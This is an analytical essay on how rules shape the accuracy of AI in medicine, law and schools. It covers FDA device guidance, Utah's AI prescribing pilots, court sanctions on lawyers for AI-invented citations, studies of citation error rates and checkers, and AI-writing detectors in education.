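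A maker's stated purpose can matter more than the technology, as it does for wristbands that estimate blood pressure. The FDA once warned WHOOP, which sells fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was a medical device even if the company sold it only for wellness. In January 2026 the agency largely reversed that position in separate guidance. A band may now estimate blood pressure if its maker avoids medical claims and meets several other conditions. The band may suggest that the wearer see a health professional, but it can't call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse wearers, who will be advised to see a doctor without being told why.

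Uncertainty about the old line also seems to have favoured bolder companies. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, when small firms asked the FDA about products like those large technology companies already sold, the agency told them to follow device rules.

Note-taking tools mostly stay outside device law because the FDA has treated help with clinical documentation as administrative work. In the new guidance, the agency also tolerates software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, as long as the software doesn't analyse the scan itself. Companies therefore have a reason to build note-taking tools that record the doctor's conclusions rather than generate new ones. The rapid growth in doctors' use of AI for notes fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

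Device law also affects how often a product changes. Makers of AI devices have mostly sold "locked" models, which give the same answer to the same input until the company releases a new version. A model that kept learning in each hospital could soon differ from the one the FDA had reviewed. Predetermined change control plans allow some changes within limits the FDA reviews in advance. Each plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, sets the tests each change must pass, and assesses the benefits and risks.

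A company might plan, for example, to retrain its lung scan tool every year on images from new scanners. It could promise to release each update only if the tool still found at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The plan wouldn't let the company extend the tool to another disease, because that would change the intended use. Such plans should make it easier to correct drift, but they work best for improvements that a developer can predict.

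IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, instead designed its product to work without a doctor's interpretation. The software examines photographs of diabetic patients' eyes and recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial in primary care clinics, where it detected 87% of patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The authorisation covered one disease, patients aged 22 or over and a particular camera.

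The company also accepted liability for the software's errors and bought malpractice insurance. That made commercial sense, since a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph has little reason to take responsibility for a program that does. A narrow product is also easier to insure. Most makers of diagnostic AI, however, still leave the final decision, and most of the liability, to a doctor.

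### Do doctors catch the software's mistakes?

The exemption assumes that professionals who can check a recommendation will reject a bad one. The FDA recognises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much. Cooley complains that the agency supports this concern with only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Medicine offers much better evidence.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After a short training round, the researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

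The exemption's last condition is based on the idea that an explanation might help doctors spot bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases with X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over the biased model alone could have been due to chance.

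These figures give a rough estimate of when unexplained AI advice does more harm than good. If a share *p* of cases gets biased advice, the gain and the loss are equal when 2.9 × (1 − *p*) = 11.3 × *p*, so *p* is about 0.20. The software would therefore help overall if fewer than about one case in five got biased advice.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who each had at least 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who saw correct advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

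All three experiments included far more errors than a good product should make, and no real patient's health was at stake, so they show that over-reliance happens but not how often it injures people. The problem isn't limited to experiments, though, because harmful advice often ended up in the final notes at the Kenyan clinics described in the previous section.

Human review is a real safeguard, but it misses some mistakes. The legal test is whether a doctor could check the advice. It would be more useful to know how often doctors catch mistakes, which a developer could measure before launch by inserting known errors into test cases, much as Dratsch and colleagues did.

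### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether doctors can safely review less of an AI's work. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules for a company that agrees to safeguards and regular reports.

In January 2026 Utah made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. The service covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI can't start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that clinicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can approve renewals in that class on its own.

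The state's medical licensing board learned about the project only after it went live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the project's immediate suspension. State officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board only advises the department, so it couldn't stop the pilot itself. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

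Doctronic published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers thought that 69% of these referrals were appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| | Reviewer agreed | Reviewer disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
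| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI referred the request to a doctor | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Reviewers therefore agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. A state spokesperson told Axios (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026) that the company's pre-launch data had shown agreement in more than 99% of cases. In more than half of the pilot's disagreements, reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious. Such caution wastes a doctor's time but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

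The 65 disputed renewals matter more. In these cases, the first doctor had asked for more information, and a second doctor usually sided with the AI. At least one of the two doctors supported the renewal in 97% of cases. This count is generous because the second doctor reviewed only the disputed renewals. If the first doctor trusted the AI and missed a dangerous drug interaction, the case would still count as a success.

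Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between doctors. In slides on the early data, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state also removed one drug from the list and arranged an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate manipulation by users. The department had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. After seven months, doctors were still reviewing every request.

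Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further by letting an AI write first prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from approved plans that use creams and other topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

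- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For about the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards.
- After that, doctors review a sample each week.

The company's description differs in some details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that two doctors must independently approve each early prescription, and that doctors will eventually review a sample of 10% of prescriptions each month. They will also review every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

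To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. The agreement target is demanding compared with Doctronic's results, where reviewers accepted 91% of recommended renewals. The safety target is much weaker. Even if the rate of serious harm were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases among the first 100 patients. At a rate of 0.6%, there would be about the same chance of seeing none among 500. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so Nolla could meet this target without showing much about how well its AI prescribes.

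Nolla's performance figures date from before the launch. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Digital Diagnostics voluntarily accepted similar responsibility.

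Utah can't waive federal law, though, so Nolla would still need premarket review for its app if the FDA required it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. The app clearly doesn't fit the exemption for decision support, because it analyses images and advises patients directly. From the second stage on, no professional checks its advice before the patient gets a prescription.

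## Do sanctions on lawyers stop AI errors from reaching the courts?

Utah's pilots let doctors review less of an AI's work as its record improves. Courts, by contrast, require lawyers to verify every citation they file, whatever tool produced it. Judges have punished lawyers for failing to do this since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, and the number of recorded cases has risen every year.

### Why courts notice invented cases

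Most court filings are public, and *Mata* showed that anyone with a good legal database can detect an invented case. The lawyers in *Mata* cited seven invented cases. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit noted in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the citation for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, led to a different case. The Fifth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

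Opposing lawyers also gain by checking citations. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from 2025, the defence filed two motions with invented citations, and the plaintiff told the court about them three days after the second. Judges sometimes order the offending lawyer to pay the opponent for this work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge awarded that sum to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. A California appeals court, cited in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), sanctioned a lawyer for invented cases but gave opposing counsel nothing, because they hadn't alerted the court.

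Other errors in filings are harder to spot. A real case cited for something it didn't decide will pass a quick lookup, so somebody has to read it. By October 2026 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had listed 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications in a public database. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of them, a party had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. Elrod thinks the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstatements of real cases. AI can also invent facts. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, and searching a legal database wouldn't catch that.

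Contracts and private advice have almost none of these checks. Suppose a small company wants to leave its lease early, and its lawyer asks a chatbot, which cites an invented ruling that forbids this. The lawyer repeats the answer in a letter that no judge or opponent sees. The company stays in the lease and pays rent for two more years without learning that the advice was wrong. A bad clause in a contract can also go unnoticed unless the parties have a dispute, and most never do. The detection rate is therefore probably high for fake cases cited in court and low for errors in most other legal work, and court records show little about how often AI misstates the law to lawyers.

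### From a $5,000 fine to suspensions

The penalty in *Mata* was $5,000, and the case was reported around the world. Willison (2025) recalled assuming that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. By May 2025, Charlotin's database held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

Professional bodies responded with guidance and training, including the American Bar Association's opinion of July 2024. Courts disagreed about whether they also needed new rules. The Fifth Circuit proposed requiring anyone who files a document to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. In many of the 13 public comments, people said the rule was unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to be accurate. The court agreed that existing rules were enough to deter misuse and dropped the proposal. In February 2026, Judge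 Elrod wrote for the same court that the problem was getting worse.

Meanwhile, some judges imposed penalties beyond fines. The table lists some of the better-known American cases. Most of the details come from a summary by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | $5,000 |
| November 2023 | *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | Suspension for a year and a day, of which the lawyer had to serve 90 days |
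| July 2025 | *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral for discipline |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | $110,204, the largest American total involving a lawyer |
| June 2026 | *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| November 2026 | Ohio Supreme Court | Indefinite suspension, partly for other violations |

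Anna Manasco, the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn*, reasoned that a fine wouldn't be enough because if fines and embarrassment worked, there wouldn't be so many earlier cases to cite (quoted in 1819 News). The three lawyers worked for Butler Snow, a large firm that had AI policies and had repeatedly warned its staff about the risks, as Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports.

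Most penalties are much milder than those in the table. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. Judges also differ in how much they tolerate. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority responded to a brief full of wrong and invented citations with a reminder to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

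The harshest punishments have often been for dishonesty as well as carelessness. The Colorado lawyer had falsely blamed an intern. In *Couvrette*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the legal claims they had supposedly supported, which the judge called a cover-up. Elrod fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500 and wrote that a more honest response would probably have earned a lighter penalty. The Ohio lawyer had been dishonest about four invented cases and owed more than $647,000 in judgments, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Mach's *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied* (2026) reports what may be Canada's first suspension of a lawyer partly over AI use.

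Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to confess when caught, but not as strong a reason to check their work before filing, because they may expect only a warning if they apologise promptly.

A suspension can be extended to other courts, though. In October 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026) extended one of the *Lnu* suspensions to immigration courts, setting a precedent for the Board of Immigration Appeals. Six months without work there could cost an immigration lawyer far more than $2,500.

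Some states have returned to the idea of a specific rule. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir describes similar proposals in Texas and California. These rules mostly restate an existing duty, but they make lawyers think about it each time they file.

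### What the case count measures

Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by generative AI and discussed the AI use more than in passing. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, although the database has a few cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. It doesn't cover all fake citations. For example, a lawyer who withdraws a bad brief before the judge comments on it won't appear. Many entries record only a warning.

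The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. A copy from May 2026 had 1,522, Vaquill found 2,184 on 12 October, and Demir found 2,203 a week later.

Some of that growth comes from better record-keeping. Of Demir's 2,203 cases, 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 were from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then.

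As with device reports, the count can also rise because use is growing, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI. If such filings rose from 10,000 to 100,000 a year while the share with an invented case fell from 2% to 0.5%, the number of bad filings would still rise from 200 to 500. Judges and their clerks also know what to look for now, so they probably catch errors they would have missed in 2023.

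Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial legal research services, provide a rough check on the American total. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's list, while Lexis had put a warning about invented citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. The two services' counts are lower but of the same order of magnitude, so Charlotin's total isn't an artefact of one person's judgment. All three sources miss errors that no court wrote about.

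### Lawyers compared with people representing themselves

A lawyer who cites an invented case can lose their licence, a threat that doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, whom American courts call "pro se" litigants. If the threat of discipline works, lawyers should cite invented cases less often than pro se litigants do, or at least their share of the incidents should fall as penalties rise.

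Their share has barely moved since late 2025:

| American cases | Lawyers | Self-represented | Self-represented share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 114 | 160 | 58% |
| June 2026 | – | – | About 60% |
| October 2026 | 587 | 885 | 60% |

The first row comes from *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), and the others come from UNC Law Library and Vaquill. Over the year, cases involving lawyers grew about fivefold, and cases involving self-represented people grew about five and a half times. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that the self-represented share had risen every year, but recent changes in these totals are small.

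The two groups changed in other ways as well, so this comparison is not a difference-in-differences result showing that professional discipline had almost no effect. AI use may have grown faster in one group than in the other, and more people now go to court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the self-represented share of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, had risen from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

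Self-represented people therefore appear in the database far more often than their share of federal cases would suggest. The threat to lawyers' licences might explain that, but so might training or access to Westlaw. Self-represented people may also use AI for more of their drafting. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints in civil rights and some other federal cases. Complaints flagged as AI-written, excluding those on standard court forms, had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.0 before ChatGPT. A complaint with 50% more citations is more likely to contain a fake one, even if the tool is no less accurate.

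Self-represented people face some penalties too, but judges treated them differently from lawyers in the 50 decisions dated 31 March to 8 April 2026 that Charlotin lists in the May copy of the database.

| Main outcome | Lawyers | Self-represented |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 1 | 9 |
| Warning or admonishment | 4 | 16 |
| Order to explain | 5 | 2 |
| Sanction, costs, or harm to the party's case | 5 | 8 |
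| Total | 15 | 35 |

Judges mostly gave self-represented people a warning or less. When they went further, they tended to strike out the brief or dismiss the case, which may hurt the litigant more than a fine. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that courts had also made at least 24 self-represented Americans pay money by early 2026. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that many of those 24 were vexatious litigants, so AI was only one reason for the penalty.

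Tougher penalties could do some harm. Liu and colleagues argue that large sanctions may lead self-represented people to give up on AI altogether if they have no reliable way to check a citation. How much they would lose by giving it up is unclear. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites Shah and Levy's data as a possible sign that AI is helping people get to court without a lawyer. But *The New Pro Se* found no evidence that AI had improved their chances of winning, and courts were more likely to dismiss the complaints flagged as AI-written.

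### Which lawyers get caught

Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, looked up the lawyers behind the 114 American cases in the October 2025 data. They came from 129 firms and public offices, because some cases involved more than one. Half of these were solo practitioners, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%.

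Solo lawyers have nobody to check their work and may not be able to afford the best databases. But small practices make up much of the American profession, so their large share of the list doesn't by itself show that they are more careless. Big firms may also be better at finding and correcting an error before a judge writes about it, though two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers are on the list.

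Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. Sanctions seem not to have deterred these lawyers, although with cases so close together, some of the filings may predate the first reprimand.

Courts usually don't find out which tool a lawyer used. The tool was named in only 34 of the 114 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In the larger October 2026 set, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of 587 cases. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 involved a product sold specifically to lawyers.

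### A specialist tool in the Sixth Circuit

One of those products was CoCounsel, the AI assistant from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes how a lawyer in Kentucky used it in a criminal appeal. A staff member uploaded documents from the lower court, CoCounsel produced a first draft, and the lawyer worked on it for six hours. The brief cited only real authorities, but it contained three invented quotations and wrong accounts of two earlier cases. It said the court in one of those cases had reversed a longer sentence, when the court had upheld it.

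The judges found the errors themselves. Their first clue was the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". A more careful lawyer would have renamed the file, leaving the court with only the text to go on.

The lawyer admitted everything promptly and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the disciplinary authorities. The client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The court didn't penalise Thomson Reuters, and its opinion makes lawyers responsible for checking the output even when the tool comes from a trusted legal supplier.

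Good evidence supports the judges' warning. In a test published in 2025, Stanford researchers found that legal research tools from Lexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The tools based their answers on retrieved documents, and some vendors had marketed theirs as free of hallucinations. Demir cites an earlier study in which general-purpose models failed on at least 58% of legal queries. Companies have since replaced the models used in both tests, so these figures don't describe today's products.

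### Newer tests

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as invented if the case didn't exist or the name and reference didn't match. The rate of invented citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

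These rates are per citation, and a brief contains many citations, so the chance that a brief includes a fake is much higher. If each of 15 citations independently has a 1.23% chance of being fake, the chance of at least one fake is 1 − 0.9877¹⁵, or about 17%. At 6.57%, it is about 64%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

Demir tested newer models in October 2026 on a different skill, identifying questions where the right answer is missing. For each of 5,314 questions, the models had to read a passage from a court opinion and pick which of five holdings (court decisions) belonged to the case it cited. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these", a sixth option offered in every question. Six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding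 in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions.

Most of the six models were small and cheap, and Demir set any reasoning to the lowest level, so a lawyer using a top model would probably do better. In real research, a tool can also keep looking when the first five results are wrong. But a lawyer who needs support for an argument would like the tool to find some, and the test reproduces that temptation.

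### Tools that check citations

The law places no direct duty on developers to prevent these errors. Sanctions may still affect what they build, because lawyers who fear them will pay to have their work checked. Charlotin has developed a citation checker called PelAIkan, and Lexis is adding labels that identify the kind of fabrication a decision discusses. It's hard to tell how much of this work is due to sanctions, since customers would want accurate citations anyway.

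Demir's study gives an idea of what a checker can do. It paired Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six language models, with a much cheaper "decision model", which gives each option a probability instead of writing text. If the two disagreed, the question went to a person.

| Share of all questions | Gemini alone | Only when both models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong holding accepted | 18.4% | 9.4% |
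| Needless human review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

Whether the second model is worth using depends on how bad a wrong citation is compared with a needless lookup. If a wrong citation is *k* times as bad, the second model helps when the harm it prevents (9.0 × *k*) is greater than the harm it adds (9.7), which is true for any *k* above about 1.1. For a lawyer who risks a $3,000 penalty to save ten minutes, *k* is far higher than that. Someone who faces no penalty might not bother with the second model, so sanctions could create demand for cautious tools without regulating the tools themselves.

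Checkers for whole passages are useful but make many mistakes. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but 59% of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8 model found only 63% of the errors, and 24% of its warnings were false alarms. The researchers put errors in half of the excerpts. Errors are presumably rarer in real filings, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

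The GPT-5 agent was worst at catching wrong page numbers, finding 53% of them. Better models won't fully solve this, because free databases often lack official page numbers and some cases. When a genuine citation was missing from CourtListener, a free database, one weaker model flagged it as an error 66% of the time. Self-represented people would have the most trouble with such false alarms, because they rarely have Westlaw or Lexis. Canada has a free national database of judgments, and a tribunal there has said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

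### Do the penalties deter?

Judges who cite the number of cases as evidence that sanctions have failed can see only the lawyers who weren't deterred. The United States has roughly 1.3 million lawyers. If 30% used AI, as the American Bar Association's survey found for 2024, that is about 390,000 users, compared with 587 recorded cases in more than three years. Even if courts had caught only one offender in twenty, about 3% of those users would have offended. Many AI users never file anything in court, so the share among litigators who use AI could be higher, but most of them seem to avoid citing fake cases.

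Sanctions may not be the reason. Lawyers checked citations long before chatbots, and they already had reason to avoid losing an argument in front of a judge. The typical fine is also too small to explain much. Suppose that checking a brief takes $600 worth of time, that one unchecked brief in ten contains a fake case, and that courts catch half of them. Skipping the check then carries a 5% risk of getting caught, so a $3,000 penalty costs $150 on average per unchecked brief. The penalty would have to reach $12,000 before the check paid for itself. Losing a licence, a client or a reputation is much worse than that, so these risks probably account for most of the deterrence.

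Some lawyers don't weigh the risk at all. The lawyer in *Farris* said he was unfamiliar with the AI tool CoCounsel, and others have told courts they had no time to check. A larger fine would do little to influence someone who doesn't know the tool can invent a quotation, but a warning on the screen or a box to tick at filing might help.

Growth in the number of cases seems to have slowed. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*, a weak source, gives 25 American cases for early 2025, 249 for the last quarter of 2025 and nearly as many for the first quarter of 2026. Charlotin's American total then rose by 434 between early June and 12 October 2026, about 100 a month, compared with 83 a month in late 2025. If AI drafting has kept spreading, errors per AI-assisted filing may be falling. Sanctions could be one cause, but better models and more checking tools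 would have the same effect.

More plausibly, the duty to verify, backed by the threat to a lawyer's career, keeps most lawyers careful, while growing use of AI produces more failures among the rest. The claim that raising fines further would help has much less support.

Researchers could use Florida's new rule to test part of this. They could draw random samples of filings from before and after the change, in Florida and in states without such a rule, and run the same citation checker on all of them. People would have to confirm the checker's warnings. Because the samples would include filings that nobody had challenged, a change in how closely judges look wouldn't distort the result. Comparing lawyers with self-represented people in the same samples would show whether a signed promise to check has more effect on people who could lose a licence.

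## What do schools show, where the rules protect data more than accuracy?

Courts catch invented cases partly because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look for them. Schools have nobody in that position. The company selling an AI tool and the district that chose it both want it to look good, and American law mostly lets them decide whether to check that it works.

### What a vendor has to promise

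Under the contractor exception in the federal student-records act, an AI company promises to use pupils' records only for the agreed service and not to pass them on without permission. California also requires contracts to describe how the company will protect the records, how it will tell families about a breach and what will happen to the records when the contract ends. The state bans vendors from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising. Since April 2026, revised federal rules for children under 13 have required companies to get separate consent before giving a child's data to others for AI training.

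Procurement adds questions about price, functions and accessibility. The table shows what this means for an imaginary AI reading tutor.

| Question about the tutor | What an American buyer usually has to require |
|---|---|
| Can the company sell pupils' data? | No, under many state laws |
| Must it report a data breach? | Yes, by contract or state law |
| Can a blind pupil use it? | Yes, under disability law |
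| How often are its explanations wrong? | Nothing |
| Do pupils read better after using it? | Nothing, except under some grants |
| Does it score some groups' work too low? | No test before purchase, though civil rights law bans discrimination |

The exception for grants comes from the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which ranks evidence in four tiers. Some federal money for struggling schools can pay only for methods in the top three tiers. The fourth tier requires little more than a plausible rationale and a plan to study the results, and most software purchases don't have to meet even that standard.

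### The Los Angeles chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District unveiled Ed, a chatbot meant to answer families' questions about grades and tests in several languages and to help improve pupils' work and attendance. Education Week (2024) reported that the district had hired AllHere, a start-up, to build it for up to $6 million over five years. By July AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, its founder had left and the district had switched Ed off.

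The district said it had closely reviewed the platform throughout development to make sure it complied with privacy law, according to a statement quoted in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024).

Chris Whiteley, AllHere's former head of software engineering, disagreed. He said Ed put pupils' personal information into every prompt, even when answering the question didn't require it, and shared it unnecessarily with other companies. He also said that overseas servers processed seven out of eight requests. This would have broken AllHere's contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD’s highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (2024). But Whiteley knew of no breach that had exposed pupils' information, and he called the danger real but theoretical (the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho will appoint task force after collapse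 of company* (2024)).

The contract apparently had the right terms, but the district didn't detect the alleged violations. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reported that Whiteley had emailed the district about them weeks before AllHere collapsed. Whiteley told the news site The 74 that he got no response. The district's inspector general interviewed him one day after the site published his allegations, according to LA School Report.

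The purchase checks also missed the company's financial trouble. LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails* reports that the district said it had seen no red flags about AllHere's solvency. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and prosecutors charged its founder with fraud two months later, Education Week (2026) reported. They alleged that the founder had misled investors too, so a closer look at the accounts might not have helped.

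The dispute was almost entirely about data and money. Ed seems to have shut down before anyone published evidence on whether its answers were right or whether it helped pupils.

### False accusations by AI-writing detectors

A teacher who pastes a named student's essay into a free AI detector may break privacy rules, but no federal law requires the detector's result to be accurate.

AI detectors have improved a lot. In 2023 Weixin Liang and other Stanford researchers tested seven of them on 91 essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Two University of Chicago economists, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, tested newer products in 2025. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero on medium and long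 passages, while a free open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. Turnitin, whose detector many schools use, says its false positive rate is below 1% for documents it scores as more than 20% AI-written. It has also said it misses about 15% of AI writing in order to keep false accusations down.

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations if most pupils are honest. Suppose pupils hand in 1,000 essays, AI wrote 100 of them, and a detector catches 85 of those.

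| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | AI essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1 | 85 | 1% |
| 1% | 9 | 85 | 10% |
| 4% | 36 | 85 | 30% |

A pupil's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each essay. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a pupil who writes 30 honest essays has a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a pupil's style once tends to do so again. Most pupils would then have a lower risk than 26%, while a few would be flagged repeatedly.

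A falsely accused pupil knows at once that the detector is wrong, whereas a patient may never learn that software missed a tumour. The pupil's main problem is proving the error. Drafts and a document's editing history can help, although someone who typed an essay in one sitting may not have much to show.

An accused pupil can normally appeal to the teacher, then to the school or a misconduct panel. The federal student-records act lets families request a hearing to correct an inaccurate record, but not to contest a teacher's judgment about a grade. A 1975 Supreme Court decision requires public schools to tell pupils what they are accused of and hear their side before suspending them, but pupils have much less protection when the penalty is a lower grade.

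Courts are a slow and expensive last resort. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to raise the grade of a pupil it had punished for using AI. Besides a detector's score, the school could show that the pupil had spent far less time in the document than classmates had and that the work cited books that didn't exist. In early 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear a student's record. Few families would go to court over one essay, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often detectors are wrong.

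### Product rules in England and the European Union

England has tried to say what a good school product does. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards date from January 2025, and a much longer version came out in January 2026. They tell suppliers to back up their claims with evidence, filter harmful content and get permission before training models on pupils' work. The newer parts go further into design:

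- A tutor should give hints before answers, and a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt.
- It should report to teachers how often each pupil tries to hand over the thinking.
- It should avoid phrases such as "I think" and anything else that makes it seem like a person.
- It should have time limits that a pupil can't bypass.

These standards are guidance, and suppliers largely assess themselves. Teachmate (2026), a company with more than 380,000 educators on its platform, published a table of how it meets each standard. Its executives had helped the department develop the standards. Under the standards on accuracy, a product should "consistently perform as intended", but there is no maximum error rate.

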